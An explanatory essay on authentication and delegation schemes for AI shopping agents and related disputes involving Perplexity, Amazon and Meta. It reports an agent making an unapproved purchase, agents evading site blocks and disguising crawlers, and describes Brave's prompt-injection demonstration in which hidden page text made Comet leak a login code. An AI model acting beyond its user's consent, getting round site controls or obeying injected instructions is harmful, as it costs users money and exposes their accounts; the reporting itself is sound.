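Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Its main addition is the "mandate", a signed record of what the customer authorised. If the customer is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the cart. The customer then approves the cart on their own device, which adds a second signature. Neither the shop nor the agent can change the price afterwards without invalidating a signature.

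If the customer would rather have the agent buy the shoes while they sleep, they sign an instruction in advance with limits such as a maximum price and a deadline. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. If the customer later disputes the charge, the bank can compare the mandates with what arrived.

Version 0.1 of the AP2 specification covers purchases with the customer present, using methods such as credit and debit cards. Starting with these was sensible because a person checks the cart before paying. But people will want agents partly so they don't have to be present, and an instruction signed in advance leaves more room for argument about what the customer meant.

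| | Web Bot Auth | Trusted Agent Protocol | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The company behind the agent | An agent that Visa has approved | The shop and the customer |
| Who checks | The website or its delivery network | The shop or its delivery network | The shop, payment companies and the bank |
| What it helps establish | Whose agent it is | Whose agent it is, and what it says it wants | What the customer allowed |
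| What record remains | The website's log of signed requests | A signed statement of the agent's purpose | A signed cart or instruction, and a payment mandate |

None of the three fully records what the agent did. The mandates can show that it bought the shoes, but not which other websites it visited first or what personal details it typed into them.

### How far the schemes have spread

Web Bot Auth is in use, although the standard is unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, created a working group for it in October 2025. The group was due to submit its specifications by 30 April 2026, according to the online explainer *web-bot-auth*. In mid-August the protocol was still a proposal by individuals (Crawlbase, 2026). The working group published its own first version in early September.

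Several large companies have started using signatures anyway. OpenAI signs the requests of Operator, its web-browsing agent, and Google has been experimenting with signatures for one of its agents. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel check signatures on behalf of websites. Because these three companies handle traffic for a great many sites, they have some of the influence that Gmail had over bulk email.

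Nobody appears to have published the share of agent requests that are signed, or the number of purchases made through Visa's or Google's scheme. The closest available figure is the number of shopping questions people ask AI, which OpenAI's economists put at about 50 million a day, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). These include requests for recommendations and prices, so the figure doesn't show how often agents buy anything.

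Cloudflare started recognising signed agents on 1 July 2025. On the same day, it began blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial in which websites could charge them for access. Crawlbase, which sells web-crawling services, thinks the timing was deliberate. Either way, a company considering signing could see that a website might use its name to let it in, charge it or shut it out.

### Cloudflare's complaint about Perplexity

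A month later Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that search engines hadn't indexed, and used each site's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may read, to ask all of them to stay out. It still got detailed answers when it asked Perplexity about the sites. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, visits arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

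Perplexity answered that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling the web to build a collection. It also said Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from Browserbase, an outside company that runs browsers for many customers.

The test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had asked bots to keep away. It is weaker evidence of how much disguised traffic came from Perplexity, which is where the two companies' accounts differ most. Signatures would have helped only in part, because Perplexity could have used them to prove that a request was its own, but not that an unsigned request came from somebody else.

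Perplexity's distinction between crawlers and assistants is somewhat persuasive. A person who opens a page in a browser doesn't consult robots.txt, and it isn't obvious that software fetching one page for that person should. Website owners may reply that they earn money when people see their pages and advertisements, and that an assistant's summary can replace the visit.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

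Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a user's own Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to identify themselves and that Comet had no permission to operate in its store. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint, as described by PPC Land. Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

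Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user, while Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel services that identify themselves (Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*).

Both companies had money at stake. Amazon said that visits by AI forced it to filter out false ad views before charging advertisers (EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*). This is a fair reason to want agents to identify themselves, but a weak reason to block one that does. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling (Jones Day, 2026). Amazon was meanwhile developing its own assistant, Rufus, and "Buy For Me", a tool that lets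 customers buy from other brands inside Amazon's app (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The appeals court paused that order eight days later and overturned it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Perplexity's assistant, Comet, worked. Comet took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions. Only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The judges therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under either hacking law. They also found Amazon's evidence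 of harm weak. Several civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

The ruling is preliminary and does not establish a general right for users to send agents to websites. It left open claims that Perplexity broke a contract or committed another civil wrong. The judges also said the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose company's servers contact the website directly. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court left its decision in place.

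Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the activity of its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did communicate with Amazon's, that would weaken the factual basis for the August decision.

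Under the decision, the user was the person who accessed the shop for the purposes of hacking law, but a Web Bot Auth signature names the company behind the agent and deliberately leaves the user out. A cautious lawyer might advise against signing, since each signature is evidence of the company's involvement, though it isn't clear that a court would give that evidence much weight.

### Why an honest agent may be turned away

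Amazon sued Perplexity for not identifying Comet, and in the same month it blocked two OpenAI programs that did identify themselves, adding ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot to its robots.txt file. The file isn't legally binding and a bot can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out, so the block depended on OpenAI respecting it.

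Muse, a Meta AI assistant that can shop for its users, had no name that Amazon could list, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026). Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. On 20 September 2026, people who sent Muse to shop at Amazon began to see a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block.

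Amazon complained that Meta never said Muse would use Amazon's store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage but cannot see them. This partly answers the concern about passwords, but it doesn't explain why Muse shouldn't identify itself. Constantin reports that Meta didn't reply to three news organisations that asked about the block.

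Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a signature, so not signing didn't guarantee access either. A simple example shows when an agent does better by signing. Suppose that 30% of the purchases people request are at shops that block every agent they recognise, and that shops recognise half of the agents that don't sign. An agent that signs fails on 30% of purchases, while one that doesn't fails on 15%. Now suppose that some other shops accept signed agents but block any unsigned ones they recognise. Signing is then better only if those other shops account for more than a further 30% of purchases.

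A shop that wants agents to identify themselves therefore has to offer something in return, such as faster service or fewer checks that a visitor is human. Visa's scheme may give agents that incentive at smaller shops, which would welcome the sale. Amazon needs outside agents less because it already has the customers and is building its own agents.

European law probably won't require an agent to identify itself to a shop's computers. According to Uuk, the EU's AI Act Service Desk says the Act's existing definitions cover agents, though agents aren't a separate category. The transparency rules cover agents intended to interact with people or to generate content. An agent that phones a shop assistant about shoe sizes would have to disclose that it is an AI, but the rules don't seem to require disclosure when the same agent fills in the shop's order form, because it is then dealing only with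 software.

### Valid signatures on actions nobody wanted

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him first. Operator was his agent and was using an account he had given it access to, so a signature on the order would have been genuine, and the grocer would have had no reason to refuse it.

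An outsider can also take control of an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a demonstration in which a tester asked Comet to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page made the assistant fetch a login code from the tester's email and post it publicly. Brave said that Perplexity's first fixes didn't fully solve the problem. The real assistant made every request in the demonstration, working inside accounts where the tester was logged in, so if Comet had signed its requests, all the signatures would have been valid.

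Comet had accepted outside input, as the Nikon camera had when it signed a picture it hadn't taken. Hardware attestation wouldn't solve this, since it could show that an agent was running the approved model even while that model was following instructions from a web page.

Signed limits do reduce the damage. Under AP2, Fowler would have had to approve the cart, and he would presumably have noticed the price of the eggs. A customer who signs an instruction in advance gets less protection. If the instruction is for "running shoes, at most $120", a hijacked agent can't buy a television, but it could still buy worthless shoes from a dishonest seller for $119, and every signature would be valid. A list of acceptable shops would help, but it would rule out some good deals from honest sellers.

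The signatures may make it harder for the customer to get the money back. A bank that sees a valid mandate may conclude that the customer authorised this purchase, when it knows only that the customer authorised a purchase of that kind. The bank would also need to know what the agent read before choosing the seller, and none of the three schemes records that.

### Proposals for delegation, and their privacy cost

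In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues proposed a scheme that covers more than payments in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third records what the user allows the agent to do and for how long. A bank could check all three before letting an agent read a statement, and could refuse to let the same agent move money if the user hadn't allowed it.

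Somebody has to turn an ordinary request into limits that a computer can check. South and colleagues suggest that software could translate a user's words into structured permissions for the user to review. A request like "nothing too flashy" is harder to translate than "at most $120", so the agent will always have some discretion that no token controls.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which Chan, Wei and colleagues published the same month, looks beyond permission to what happens when something goes wrong. They discuss ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them, certify how an agent behaves, report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Undoing the purchase would have been more useful to Fowler than proof of who bought the eggs. But shops and banks would have to cooperate, and because they would bear much of the cost of reversing a sale, they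 may prefer to refuse agents they don't know.

Better answers to the four questions mean less privacy for the user. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a signing key, because websites could use it to track that person. Their scheme identifies the agent's company instead, and they say that anyone who doesn't want their agent identified should use something else. But a bank deciding whether to release money has to know which customer gave permission, so delegation tokens and mandates must identify the user.

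A signed mandate is also harder to disown than an ordinary shop log. That helps a customer whose agent exceeded its limits, but it is a problem for someone who bought a pregnancy test or a banned book and later faces an employer, a relative or a government with a copy of the record. The agent's company could keep private which user each signature belongs to and give shops only a single-use code, much as Google's Pixel uses a new certificate for each picture. A court could still order the company to identify the user, as it might order Apple to hand over its private record of which sensor took which photograph.
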